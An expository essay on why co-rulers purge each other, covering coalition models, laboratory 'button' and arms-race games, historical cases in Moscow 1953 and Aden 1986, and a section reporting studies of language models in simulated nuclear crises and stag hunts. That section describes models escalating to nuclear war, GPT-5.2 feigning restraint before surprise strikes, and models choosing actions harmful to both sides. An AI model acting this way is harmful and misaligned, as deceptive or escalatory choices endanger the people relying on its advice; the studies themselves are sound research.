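Suppose there are three rulers, and A has 42% of the power, B 33% and C 25%. In peace, they divide the spoils in the same proportions. The table shows what the more reluctant partner in each pact could expect to get, taking into account the later fight between the two partners.

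| Pact | Reluctant partner | His share in peace | Expected share, α = 2 | Expected share, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B against C | B | 33% | 34% | 23% |
| B and C against A | C | 25% | 24% | 17% |

At α = 2, B accepts A's offer to get rid of C, although he knows that A will attack him afterwards and will probably win. He still has a chance of winning, as Stalin's early allies in the Politburo may have believed they had. At α = 5, both pacts fail because the stronger ruler is too likely to win the second fight.

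At α = 5, B can also attack A without asking C. If C stays out, A will probably win and then destroy C, so C can expect only 10%. If C joins B, he can expect 17%. C would have preferred the 25% he could expect in peace, but B's attack has removed that option, so he joins. B can then expect 67%, so he gains from attacking even if the fighting destroys half of everything there is to share.

Polborn and Polborn conclude that for most values of α no division of power among three rulers is stable. A division is stable only if all three rulers differ substantially in power and fights are neither too predictable nor too random. The closer the three are to equality, the wider the range of α in which two of them would gain by agreeing to purge the third. An agreement to give every co-ruler the same number of robots would not improve stability in this model.

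### Telling fear from calculation

In these coalition models, no ruler attacks because he fears an imminent attack. To keep the analysis manageable, Polborn and Polborn assume that a ruler who decides against attacking will receive his peacetime share from then on. They acknowledge that his choice could depend on whether he expects the others to attack him if he does nothing. Every ruler also knows how powerful the others are and what they want. Rulers carry out a purge because they gain from it, and the victims may have been harmless.

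The two explanations can reinforce each other. Among five rulers of nearly equal strength, any three can remove the other two. If A has no idea which three will combine, he has a 40% chance of being a victim, which is above his break-even probability of one third. He may strike because he fears a calculated purge.

It is still useful to know which motive is at work, and the number of rulers offers one test. Acemoglu and colleagues predict that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones. If suspicions merely add up, pairs should be safer than threes, because each ruler has only one colleague to fear. Comparing how long juntas last after they form would be better than counting surviving ones, since a pair that fell out within a week may never have been recorded as a junta. A finding in favour of threes would be only weak evidence against fear, because threes would also do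 well in a fear model in which survivors punish attackers.

The timing of purges may be more informative. In the model with certain outcomes, a stable group breaks up only when its members or their strength change, for example when one dies or acquires a new army. Fear can break up a group without any such change, after a false alarm or an unexplained troop movement. A purge that follows a scare, with no change in anyone's strength, would therefore point to fear.

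Failed coups are less useful for telling the two explanations apart, because both predict a purge afterward. A ruler who has just survived a coup has learned that some of his colleagues are dangerous, and his opponents are weakened for a while. *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize*, which accompanies a study of how dictators concentrate power, notes that purges are known to follow failed coups.

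A ruler's refusal to join a purge is also evidence of his motives. If C turns down a share in a purge that is almost certain to succeed, and tells his confidants that he would be the next victim, he is reasoning as the coalition models assume. If he attacks B because he has heard that B's police are moving, even though attacking leaves him worse off than peace would, he is acting from fear of surprise attack. His public statements are weak evidence, since rulers who remove their colleagues nearly always accuse them of plotting. Papers written before the purge are better evidence, especially if they show what he would have done had he known for certain that B was harmless.

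## Experiments with people and with language models

Historians can rarely know what a frightened ruler would have done if he had known that his fellow ruler was harmless. Experimenters can easily test this in a laboratory by giving two people the power to hurt each other, then taking it away from one and seeing whether the other still attacks.

### Attacks that bring no gain

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, studied fear of attack with a simple game. Two players who know nothing about each other sit at separate computers. Each has 1,500 yen and a button on the screen. If neither presses it within 60 seconds, both keep their money. A player who presses pays 100 yen, and the other loses 1,000 yen and can no longer press. If both press, only the faster press counts.

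For a player who cares only about money, V is 1,500 yen, F is 1,400 and S is 500. W is 950 if each player is equally likely to be faster when both press. V exceeds F, so he has no predatory motive and gains by pressing only if the other player was going to press too. A spiteful player might press anyway, because a successful attack leaves him 900 yen ahead of his opponent.

In a follow-up study, *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), almost half of the players pressed the button when both players in a pair could attack. In the control condition only one player in each pair had a working button, so he could hurt the other but had nothing to fear. One of these 26 players pressed it. The control removed only one motive, the fear of being attacked, and nearly all of the attacks disappeared.

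It is less clear why the players were afraid. Roughly 4% of players in the control were hawks, well below this game's break-even probability of 100 ÷ (100 + 450), or 18%. Calculating players who knew this and cared only about money could all have held back. (With only 26 players in the control, the true share of hawks could be as high as a fifth, which would be enough to start a fear spiral.) Either the players thought strangers were more spiteful than they are, or they expected strangers to be frightened. Simunovic concludes in *The Preemptive Strike Game*, a thesis about the same experiments, that many people will attack merely because an opponent can harm them, even if he has no sensible reason to do so.

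Abbink and de Haan (2014) found evidence for the first explanation in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*. In their experiment, two players build up earnings over many rounds, and in any round either can "deactivate" the other. The victim loses everything he has earned, earns much less from then on, and can no longer strike back. The attacker gains no money. They ran four versions to separate spite, fear of spite, and trust. Subjects showed no pure spite but strongly feared it in others. According to Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, fear led up to 80% of subjects to strike.

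In Baliga and Sjöström's fear spiral, the rulers know exactly how common hawks are. If the students in these games overestimated how common hawks were, their fear was partly a mistake, and better information might have reduced it. An experimenter could test this by telling players, before they start, how few people press the button when they are safe from attack.

Abbink and de Haan also found that mutual trust could considerably reduce hostility. This is the more hopeful result for co-rulers, who deal with each other for years, whereas players of the button game meet once and anonymously.

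Both experiments show that fear can make people harm others at their own expense, which they would almost never do if they felt safe. They are weaker evidence of how often co-rulers would do this. A student who strikes loses 100 yen and takes some money from a stranger, whereas a ruler who strikes may have to kill someone he knows. The ruler would hesitate more, but he would also lose far more by waiting too long.

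### Do people strike when the payoffs favour it?

Experimenters have since repeated the button game with different payoffs. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016), each player received 500 yen, and an attack cost the attacker 100 yen and the victim 400. In the 2017 follow-up, 176 Hokkaido University students each started with 1,000 yen, and an attack cost the victim 500. Mifune and colleagues point out that the game resembles a stag hunt if one takes the payoff from a mutual attack to be the average of the payoffs from winning and losing the race. On that assumption the three versions compare as follows.

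| Experiment | V | F | W | S | Break-even probability | Players who struck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues | 1,500 | 1,400 | 950 | 500 | 18% | Almost half |
| *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* | 1,000 | 900 | 700 | 500 | 33% | 19% |
| Mifune and colleagues, one against one | 500 | 400 | 250 | 100 | 40% | About 40% |

In all three versions the break-even probability is below one half, so striking is the risk-dominant choice. A substantial minority struck each time. An individual's choice therefore can't be predicted by assuming that people always make the risk-dominant choice, which would mean everyone struck, or that they always settle on the outcome both like best, which would mean nobody did.

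The break-even probability does not predict the order of the strike rates either. It is highest in the 2016 version, yet twice as many players struck there as in the 2017 version. A difference in procedure may be responsible. In 2016, every player first rehearsed a win, a loss and a round without an attack, then had five minutes to decide. Losing 400 of 500 yen, even in a rehearsal, may have made the danger more vivid. Mifune and colleagues suspect that the forced deliberation influenced their results.

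The table also shows whether the players who struck out of fear were right to do so. In the 2013 game, with half of the players striking, a player earns 1,000 yen on average by holding back and 1,175 by striking. Striking earns more there because so many opponents strike. In the 2016 game, with 40% striking, both choices earn 340 yen. In the 2017 game, holding back earns about 904 yen and striking 861. Fear therefore justified striking among the students in the 2013 game, while those who struck in the 2017 game earned less than they would have by holding back. No one in either game could gain by striking a peaceful opponent.

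Most of the strikers seem to have decided before the game started. In 2016, those who pressed in one-against-one games took an average of 0.6 of the 30 seconds available. They did not gradually lose their nerve. This fits a game in which only the first strike counts and players get no news while the clock is running, but a co-ruler would constantly receive reports about his colleagues.

The 2017 study sorted students into arbitrary groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Students struck members of their own group and the other group at exactly the same rate. However, 30% of men struck, compared with 5% of women. If that difference held among rulers, a group of male rulers would be more likely to strike than the average of 19% suggests.

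### Three people against one

Mifune and colleagues also let groups of three play as one side, sharing a computer and deciding together in a soundproof room. Among the 399 students, groups facing a single person struck about twice as often as groups facing groups or individuals facing either kind of opponent, who all struck at about the same rate. The researchers had expected people to strike more often when they faced a group.

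Each group member faced the same stakes as a person playing alone. One explanation from Mifune and colleagues is that a group may see a lone player as unusually dangerous, because his attack costs the group 1,200 yen in all, three times what the group's attack costs him. Another is that the groups expected a lone opponent to be terrified of them and therefore likely to attack. If so, they were wrong, because lone players facing a group were no more aggressive than usual.

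The second explanation resembles the story of the householder and the burglar, except that here the stronger side acts on this reasoning. A coalition of co-rulers might make the same mistake about an isolated colleague. Its members could be confident of their own peaceful intentions, reason that he must be frightened of them, and attack him because they think fear makes him dangerous. The experiment cannot confirm that the groups reasoned this way.

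A leader may also change how a group behaves. *Preemptive Strikes or not* (Song, 2023) describes three experiments with a group version of the game. In the first, players facing a threat felt intense fear and hope but did not act differently. The other two each added a feature of real groups, punishment in one and leadership in the other, and players facing a threat then tended to attack first.

All of these games have only two sides, so the effect of adding more rulers has to be calculated. Suppose that each of A's colleagues strikes with a probability of 19%, like the students in the 2017 experiment, and that A has the same payoffs as those students, so he does better to strike if the chance of being attacked is above 33%. With one such colleague, A does better to hold back. With two, the chance that at least one strikes is 1 − 0.807², or 35%, and he does slightly better to strike. With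 four, it is 58%. This calculation depends on the same assumptions as the earlier one with four rivals. It also keeps the colleagues' strike rate at 19%, although they too would have more rivals to fear.

### Weapons, secrecy and a shared income

The button game gives both players the same weapon at the start, but Abbink and colleagues had their subjects build weapons. The subjects, 228 students at an Australian university, played in pairs for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, a player earned between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars from a lottery. He could buy a rocket for 1 dollar, usable from the next round on, and could strike for 1.50. A strike by the player with more rockets ruined the other, who lost everything he had earned, received only a tenth of his later earnings, and could not strike again. If the player with fewer rockets struck, he ruined only himself, and if they had equal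 numbers, a strike ruined both.

No player could make money directly by striking, and players who cared only about money and believed the same of each other would never have bought a rocket. The pairs behaved as follows in four versions of the game.

| Version | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|
| Both start with no rockets and see each other's stock | 13 of 29 (45%) |
| The same, but neither can see the other's stock | 3 of 29 (10%) |
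| One player starts half a rocket ahead, and both see this | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| The same, with an income that both must agree to share | 7 of 26 (27%) |

In the first version, players struck only when they were ahead. One player got ahead in 17 pairs and struck in 13 of them, usually at once. In the other 12 pairs, both players bought a rocket in every round and stayed level. Neither struck, but both spent heavily on rockets.

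Strictly speaking, these strikes were preventive, not preemptive. A player who is ahead cannot be hurt in the current round, because an attack by his opponent would ruin only the opponent. The danger is that his opponent will buy another rocket while he does not, and overtake him.

That reading also explains how some unequal pairs kept the peace. In the third version nine pairs had no strike, and in seven of these the players kept at least one and a half rockets apart. With that gap, the weaker player can buy a rocket and still be behind, so the stronger one can risk waiting. With a gap of half a rocket, a single purchase reverses their positions. Fifteen of the 21 strikes in this version came at a gap of half a rocket, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because nine of the fifteen came in the first round, when no other gap was possible.

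In the experiment, a small lead that the other side could overturn in one move led to more strikes than an equal start, while a secure lead often went with peace. This is relevant to Chassang and Padró i Miquel's argument that great inequality can help peace. Two co-rulers with 51 and 49 drones might be in more danger than two with 70 and 30 if a drone factory could reverse the smaller lead in a week.

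Fear was probably not the only motive in this game. A strike costs 1.50, less than two rockets, so a player who expects his opponent to keep arming can save money by ending the race. Abbink and colleagues mention this possibility. Three players also struck in the last round, when their opponents could no longer harm them, which looks more like spite. The study has no version in which only one player can ever strike, so it separates fear from other motives less well than the button game does.

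Hiding the rockets had the largest effect. In 16 of the pairs that could not see each other's stocks, one player was ahead at some point without knowing it, and none of these pairs had a strike. The three strikes that did occur ruined both players, and one was a mistake, as the player later admitted. Players spent about as much on rockets as before (7.60 dollars on average, compared with 7.22).

Schelling's model accounts for this result, because it shows that restraint is easier when a surprise attack may fail. A player who cannot see his opponent's stock does not know whether a strike will ruin the opponent, both of them, or only himself. But hiding the stocks protects the players because of the rule that a strike on an equal or stronger opponent destroys the attacker. If A's surprise attack on B would probably succeed however many robots B had, hiding the number would not deter A, who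 might even overestimate it.

In the fourth version, the players could also bargain over $7 in each round. If they agreed within a minute how to divide it, each got his share; otherwise, each got his lottery winnings. Nearly all pairs in which nobody struck agreed every time, and 89% of the outcomes were equal splits of $3.50 each. That is only 10 cents more than the best lottery prize and $1.80 more than the worst, but a strike ended the bargaining for good, and the share of pairs with a strike fell from 70% to 27%.

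In the terms used for co-rulers, the shared income raises V and leaves F almost unchanged. It is also the closest thing in these experiments to joint rule, in which each ruler gets benefits that exist only while the others cooperate. But it did not reassure everyone, and two players who started ahead still struck in the first round, before learning what their partners were like.

Abbink, Dong and Huang later studied preventive attacks in *Preventive Wars* (2022). In each of two stages, a rising power makes an offer to a declining one, which accepts it or fights. Between the stages the rising power becomes more likely to win a war. There were fewer preventive wars when this shift was smaller and when the rising power could commit itself in advance. Communication and repeated play also reduced the number of wars. The result on commitment suggests that some of the wars happened because the rising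 power could not commit itself.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A language model is an AI system, trained on very large amounts of text, that can answer questions, argue and choose among options a user describes. Researchers have begun to put such models in the position of national leaders. These experiments are relevant if rulers come to rely on language models for advice in a crisis or to direct their forces, but they do not show how human rulers would behave.

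*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises two of the early studies, which date from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive and easily influenced by how the scenario was worded. Payne notes that most of the early work used single decisions or simplified payoffs, so the models could not build a reputation or learn about an opponent.

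Payne therefore had models play each other over many turns. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all since replaced by newer versions. They played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model led one of two invented nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. In every turn, it first assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose its actual move, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time.

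They picked their actions from a list of 30, ranging from complete surrender through diplomatic protests and conventional war to the nuclear destruction of the enemy's cities. Payne gave each action a number, which the models did not see. An all-out conventional war is 100, the first use of a nuclear weapon on a military target is 450, and full strategic nuclear war is 1,000. When a side chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that an accident would push it further up the list, and the opponent saw only the result.

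At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and in 76% at least one side reached the level of threatening a strategic nuclear strike. Full nuclear war happened only three times, and in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action, which an accident escalated. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions.

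These rates are weak evidence about fear because of how the game is scored. The side that takes the more violent action gains territory in proportion to the difference, and a side that gets far enough ahead wins. One side's gain is always the other's loss, so mutual restraint earns no reward, whereas it would for co-rulers who all prefer V. A model that escalated against a peaceful opponent was doing what the rules rewarded. Most of the games therefore mainly test the predatory motive, with fear only as an added factor.

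### The scenario built on fear of a first strike

One of Payne's seven scenarios concerns fear directly. He told each side that its opponent was preparing a massive preemptive nuclear strike and might launch within hours. He also told them that the side that struck first would probably survive, that the side that hesitated would be annihilated, and that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". The game ended after 15 turns.

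If the model believes this prompt, striking is the right choice by the break-even formula, whatever the exact payoffs, because holding back leads to S with near certainty. The prompt excludes V, the case in which the opponent is not planning an attack, even though both sides received the same alarm and at least one of the two reports had to be premature. So the scenario mainly tests how a model responds to a frightening report that may be false.

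The three models handled the scenario differently. Against GPT-5.2, Gemini chose full nuclear war by the fourth turn, the only time in the tournament that a model did so deliberately. Its reasoning was that the window for preemptive action was closing and that GPT-5.2's three consecutive final nuclear warnings were probably a cover for its last preparations. GPT-5.2 played the scenario twice, winning one game and losing the other. In one of those games it chose a final nuclear warning, which an accident turned into full nuclear war.

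Claude began its game against Gemini by sending its forces back to the start line. It noted that the intelligence was only moderately reliable and that acting on a false report could set off the war it wanted to prevent. On the fourth turn it described a spiral in which each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it eased off. Gemini did the same, but Claude then gradually escalated beyond it and won. Reading the alarm cautiously did not lead to a stable peace, because the scoring still rewarded the side that exploited the other's restraint.

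Suppose that A and B each rely on a language model to assess their spies' reports. Given a false report that B's robots are about to attack, A's model may recommend a strike if it behaves like Gemini, or warn that the report is doubtful if it behaves like Claude. The advice A gets would depend on which model it bought, and B may not know which one that was. This example extrapolates far from a small number of games, and Payne stresses that 21 games are enough to identify major patterns but not to establish all of them with confidence.

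### The effect of a deadline

Payne's most striking finding concerns time limits. In nine games, the models knew only that play would stop after 40 turns at the latest. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever was ahead at the deadline won. The table's win counts exclude games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action without a deadline | Average action with a deadline |
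|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

The deadline hardly changed the average level of violence that Claude and Gemini chose, but it changed GPT-5.2's a great deal. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one game that was due to end at turn 20, it built up a record of restraint for 18 turns, then launched several nuclear strikes at once on turn 19. Its opponent, Gemini, had just cited GPT-5.2's habit of threatening more than it carried out.

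Some of the deadline scenarios also had higher stakes, such as the destruction of the regime, and Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the two effects. But GPT-5.2 also escalated in the two deadline scenarios that did not threaten the state's survival, a race for mineral deposits and a military standoff, and it won all four of its games in them. This makes the deadline a more likely cause than the stakes, though the mineral race also put pressure on the players by giving everything to the winner.

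In the repeated game of joint rule, if the last day is fixed, rulers who reason backwards from it attack at the start. GPT-5.2 instead held back for most of the game and attacked near the end, when it was losing and, as it wrote, there was "no future turn to recover". If human rulers behaved the same way, a joint government with a fixed term could look stable for years and then become dangerous in its last months, especially for whoever was ahead.

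The students in the arms-race experiment also knew which round would be the last, but many of them struck early. Six of the 13 strikes in the first version came in the second round. The rules probably explain the difference. A student who ruined his opponent early was safe for the rest of the game and no longer had to buy rockets. GPT-5.2 could not make itself safe by striking early at little loss, and it lost nothing by being behind until the deadline arrived.

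### Language models in stag hunts

The rules of Payne's games rewarded escalation, so none of the games was a stag hunt. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested models on stag hunts and other simple games in *GT-HARMBENCH*. They started from a public catalogue of more than 1,600 risks from AI and used GPT-5.1 to turn suitable ones into short stories, each with two players, two choices per player, and the payoff order of a particular game. In one story, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while his rival makes the same decision. Filtering left 1,535 stories, of which 317 were stag hunts. They gave the stories to 15 models and recorded how often each model chose the action best for both players together.

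In the stag hunts, the models chose that action 57% of the time on average, ranging from 20% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 85% for Gemini 3 Flash and a small model, Qwen3 8B. The table compares some of the models across three games.

| Model | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 70% | 98% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 59% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 18% | 91% |
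| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% | 2% | 54% |
| Average of all 15 | 57% | 47% | 77% |

The averages follow the order the theory of the three games would suggest, with the least cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and the most in chicken. The figure for chicken is somewhat inflated because, in many of those stories, an outcome where only one player gives way is as good for the two players combined as mutual restraint, and so counts as a success.

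Individual models do not follow the pattern. Gemini 3 Flash behaved almost like a textbook player with no ill will, cooperating when that was the best response to a cooperating partner and refusing when it was not. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated less often in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma, although cooperation can be a player's best choice only in the stag hunt. Perhaps the selfish choice is easier to recognise as harmful in a prisoner's dilemma than in a stag hunt, where it can pass for ordinary caution. That would be dangerous for co-rulers, because their strikes would nearly always pass for caution.

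There are reasons not to read too much into the 57%. Cobben and colleagues associate the stag hunt with choices such as whether to adopt safe practices, so many of the stories probably involve no attack. Models wrote the stories and mostly judged their quality, although two people who classified a sample of 30 agreed on 26. The averages also do not show how strong the temptation was in each story, so readers cannot tell how many models struck only when the break-even probability was low. The models rarely seemed to realise that they were being tested, however. Cobben and colleagues found signs of this in well under 1% of cases in the written reasoning of ten models.

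Cobben and colleagues tried several changes to the rules, including letting players communicate or commit themselves. Some changes helped, and adding a mediator worked best, with an improvement of up to 31%.

### Where people and models differ

Two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, took part in both studies. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was by far the most restrained model and Gemini was among the most violent. In the stag hunts of Cobben and colleagues, however, Gemini cooperated nearly three times as often as GPT-5.2. A ruler who had tested the models in only one of these situations would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. Tests of people could mislead in the same way, but a student who plays both the button game and a nuclear crisis at least brings the same reluctance to hurt others to each.

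Neither people nor models reliably reach the outcome that is best for both sides, even when nobody would gain by leaving it. In the button games, between a fifth and a half of the players struck, and in the stag hunts, 43% of the models' choices were wrong for the pair. These percentages come from different games, so they don't show that people are slightly calmer than models.

Deterrence appeared stronger among the students than among the language models. In the arms-race experiment, no student attacked an opponent whose stock he could see was equal to his own, because an attack would have ruined both. In Payne's tournament, nuclear threats and attacks made the opponent step back only 25% of the time. But the students stood to lose all the money they had earned, while a model hit by a nuclear attack lost some of its imaginary forces and perhaps some territory. These studies don't show how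 models would act if their choices controlled real weapons.

Payne also had each model play two leaders, one cautious and concerned about his image, the other unpredictable, cunning and willing to take high risks. He reports that each model's habits persisted across both roles, which suggests that the character did not determine the result. But in most scenarios he told even the cautious leader that backing down would be a disaster. Students in the button game had no such instructions and did not see the words "attack" or "opponent".

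The largest difference between the two kinds of study is that the experiments with people had a control condition in which players had nothing to fear, and the model studies did not. In that condition, almost all the students left the other player alone. Payne's models exploited opponents who had shown that they would hold back, above all GPT-5.2 in the open-ended games, but the rules rewarded this. Cobben and colleagues counted harmful choices without separating those made from fear. Researchers could easily have a model play the button game against an opponent who can strike and again against one who cannot. A model that pressed only when the opponent could strike would be reacting to fear as the students did, and could perhaps be reassured. If it pressed in both versions, it would be dangerous to the other rulers however peaceful they were.

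## What history shows about attacks made from fear

Fear of a surprise attack has very rarely started a war between states. Dan Reiter's *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) defines a war as preemptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected the other side to attack soon. According to an essay published by the Carnegie Council, he counted only three such wars in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War of 1967.

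Germany's war plan in 1914 would fail if Russia finished mobilising first. In the autumn of 1950 American-led troops were advancing through North Korea towards the Chinese border, and China's leaders feared they would cross it. In 1967 Egypt moved its army into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel struck on 5 June and destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground within hours, so the first-strike advantage in that case was enormous.

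Reiter attributed the rarity of such wars mainly to politics. A state that attacks first looks like the aggressor and may lose the support of its allies and its own citizens. On the morning of 6 October 1973 the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, knew that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. Her chief of staff wanted to bomb Syria first, but she refused because she thought the United States would be less willing to help if Israel attacked first. In the running example, suppose that such blame lowers A's payoffs by 2 points whenever he attacks. F falls from 8 to 6 and W from 4 to 2, and the break-even probability rises from one third to two thirds.

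The Carnegie Council essay gives another reason. A government can rarely be certain whether a rival's mobilisation is aggressive or defensive, so it usually waits. Under the break-even formula, however, a one in three chance of attack is enough to justify striking first, given the payoffs in the running example. If governments wait until they are nearly sure, either a needless war is far worse for them than the example assumes or they do not follow the formula's reasoning.

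Reiter counted three preemptive wars, but not how often states feared an imminent attack. Three would be a lot if they had feared one ten times in that century, and very few if they had feared one a thousand times. He also counted only wars between states, so his count could not include a president who shot his colleagues.

### Rulers in one capital

A first strike is easier between co-rulers than between states. An invading army has to assemble and move to the border, and the neighbour can often see this happening. Co-rulers live in the same city and sometimes meet in the same room, so a few bodyguards may be enough to kill a rival. With no border between them, a threatening troop movement is also harder to tell from an ordinary one. A ruler who strikes first risks less political damage than Meir did, because if he wins he can call his dead colleagues traitors on the radio and nobody is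 left in office to contradict him.

According to Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, an online lesson, preemptive war occurs when the advantage of striking first outweighs the damage from war. No peaceful division of the stakes can then satisfy both sides. Suppose A and B share something worth 1, and whoever strikes first has a 55% chance of winning it. Each ruler then wants at least 0.55 minus the damage he would suffer in a war. Both can be satisfied if that damage is at least 0.05 for each of them. If the first to strike wins 95% of the time, the damage has to be at least 0.45 each. Most wars between states probably meet the first condition easily. A fight between co-rulers may not meet the second, and then at least one of them has a predatory motive, whatever division they agree on.

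Philip Roessler has done the most to connect rivalry between states with rivalry inside one government. In his 2016 book *Ethnic Politics and State Power in Africa*, he assumed that ethnically divided weak states are anarchic systems, where power rests on the threat of force and peace rests on credible promises not to use it (Marks 2019, *Philip Roessler, Ethnic Politics and State Power in Africa*). He could then use theories of international relations to study rivals within a government.

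For his 2011 article, Roessler combined an existing dataset on which ethnic groups held power with his own records of the ethnicity of the people behind coups and rebellions. He found that excluding ethnic groups from power makes a coup less likely but a civil war more likely. His main estimate is a sixteenfold rise in rebellion by purged allies and their kin over three years. Bleck (2020), reviewing Roessler's book *Ethnic Politics and State Power in Africa*, notes that he tested the argument across 35 African countries.

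A ruler may accept this exchange because a coup happens in the capital and can be over in a day, while a rebellion usually starts far away. The review of Roessler's book on PRIO's website describes such leaders as preferring to fight in the bush. Suppose that an ally who stays in the government has a 10% chance of attempting a coup within three years, and that half of all attempts succeed. He also has a 1% chance of rebelling from the provinces, and one rebellion in ten reaches the capital. The ruler's total risk of losing power is about 5.1%. If he purges the ally, the chance of a coup falls almost to nothing and the chance of a rebellion rises to 16%, so his total risk falls to about 1.6%. These figures are invented, apart from the factor of sixteen, but they show how a purge can make sense for the ruler even when it is disastrous for the country.

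The estimate is good evidence that purges and rebellions tend to occur together, but weaker evidence that purges cause rebellions. Rulers presumably purge the allies they think most dangerous, and some of those men would have rebelled anyway. Roessler's earlier dissertation, *Risking War*, traced many African civil wars to rulers' responses to failed coups and similar crises. A failed coup gives a ruler a real reason for fear, but also an excuse to remove people he already wanted to be rid of. Individual cases give more evidence of what the rulers knew.

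### Moscow, 1953

Joseph Stalin died on 5 March 1953, and several of his lieutenants took over the Soviet Union together. Georgy Malenkov headed the government and Nikita Khrushchev ran the party's central apparatus. Nikolai Bulganin became minister of defence, with Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the most famous Soviet commander of the Second World War, as a deputy. Lavrenty Beria took charge of an interior ministry that now included the secret police. He had his own divisions of troops, and his men guarded the Kremlin and the other leaders.

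Beria's colleagues had reason to be afraid of him. He had run the secret police during some of Stalin's worst years, and he knew what each of them had done. By Khrushchev's later account, Beria was preparing to seize power, and Khrushchev approached the others one by one to persuade them to act. This was the dangerous part of the plan, since any of them could have saved himself by telling Beria. Malenkov was the greatest risk, because he had been Beria's closest ally.

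Beria does not seem to have expected anything. On 26 June he came to a meeting of the Presidium, the ruling committee, where his colleagues denounced him. Zhukov and a group of armed officers entered from a nearby room and arrested him. They kept him in the Kremlin until dark, because his own men were guarding the building, and then smuggled him out by car. Army tanks moved into Moscow. In December a secret court condemned him, and an officer shot him the same day.

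The move against Beria was a preventive attack. No one has produced convincing evidence that he was about to seize power in June, and his conduct that spring is hard to reconcile with such a plan. He released more than a million prisoners and dropped the fabricated case against the Kremlin's doctors. His colleagues might well have expected him to dominate them within a year or two, when it would have been too late to resist. Fear explains why all of them joined, including Malenkov, who lost his main ally. Khrushchev, who gained most, may also have acted from ambition.

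In 1957 Malenkov and a former foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, tried to remove Khrushchev and failed. Malenkov was sent to manage a power station in Kazakhstan, Molotov became ambassador to Mongolia, and nobody was shot. By then none of the leaders personally controlled the secret police as Beria had, so Khrushchev had less to fear from letting his defeated rivals live. Sparing them also gave later rivals less reason to strike first, because they could expect to survive a defeat.

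### Aden, 1986

The case closest to the models took place in South Yemen, a small Soviet-backed Marxist state. Its ruling party's leaders had fought the British together in the 1960s and had quarrelled ever since. Their divisions were tribal, regional and ideological, according to an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment (2022), but the old leaders' personal ambitions made them much worse.

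President Ali Nasir Muhammad's main opponents in the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, were the vice-president, Ali Antar, and the defence minister, Salih Muslih Qasim. Their figurehead was Abd al-Fattah Ismail, a former president who had returned from exile in Moscow in 1985. Fred Halliday, a specialist on the region, wrote in *Catastrophe in South Yemen* (MERIP, 1986) that Ali Nasir seemed to have the navy and most of the air force, and that the army split. Its tank corps in Aden, which Ali Antar had formed when he was defence minister, fought for the opposition.

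President Ali Nasir and his opponents frightened each other for months. After disputed party elections in June 1985, his opponents handed out weapons to their followers. One who survived told the Los Angeles Times (*Vicious Little War*, 1986) that the president had first plotted to eliminate them the month before. He said the party's Central Committee had defused that crisis with a resolution renouncing violence. In October a party congress kept Ali Nasir as president but gave his opponents control of the Politburo, whose approval he needed for any important decision.

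MERIP's *The Last Days of Ali Nasir* (1986), a translation of two dispatches from the French newspaper *Le Monde*, follows the last weeks in detail. When Ali Nasir returned from a winter holiday, his security chief gave him a report warning of an assassination attempt, and he became obsessed with the threat. In early January one of his opponents proposed a toast at the Bulgarian embassy to "our new secretary-general". The horrified Bulgarians told the Soviets, who warned Ali Nasir. At dawn on 13 January Ali Antar told a Lebanese mediator that if the president rejected his proposals that day, he would take out his gun and shoot himself. The mediator immediately told Ali Nasir, who may have been struck less by the suicide threat than by the news that his opponents meant to force a decision that morning.

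Ali Nasir had called the Politburo together for ten o'clock but did not attend. Survivors told the Los Angeles Times that his bodyguards brought in his briefcase and a flask of tea, then opened fire. They shot Ali Antar in the back. The members were armed, as usual, and some fired back from under the conference table while their own guards ran towards the noise. Several escaped. Ali Nasir had meanwhile driven to Abyan, his home region, according to *Massacre of rivals triggered S. Yemen war* (NZPA-NYT), a New York Times report reprinted in New Zealand.

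The attack killed the most important opponents but failed. Tanks loyal to Ali Antar entered the fighting on the first day. The army's officers learned of his death three or four days later, and the news reportedly turned them against the president. Halliday thought this had probably decided the war. Ali Nasir fled within two weeks. By then thousands of people had died, including perhaps half of the regime's leading figures.

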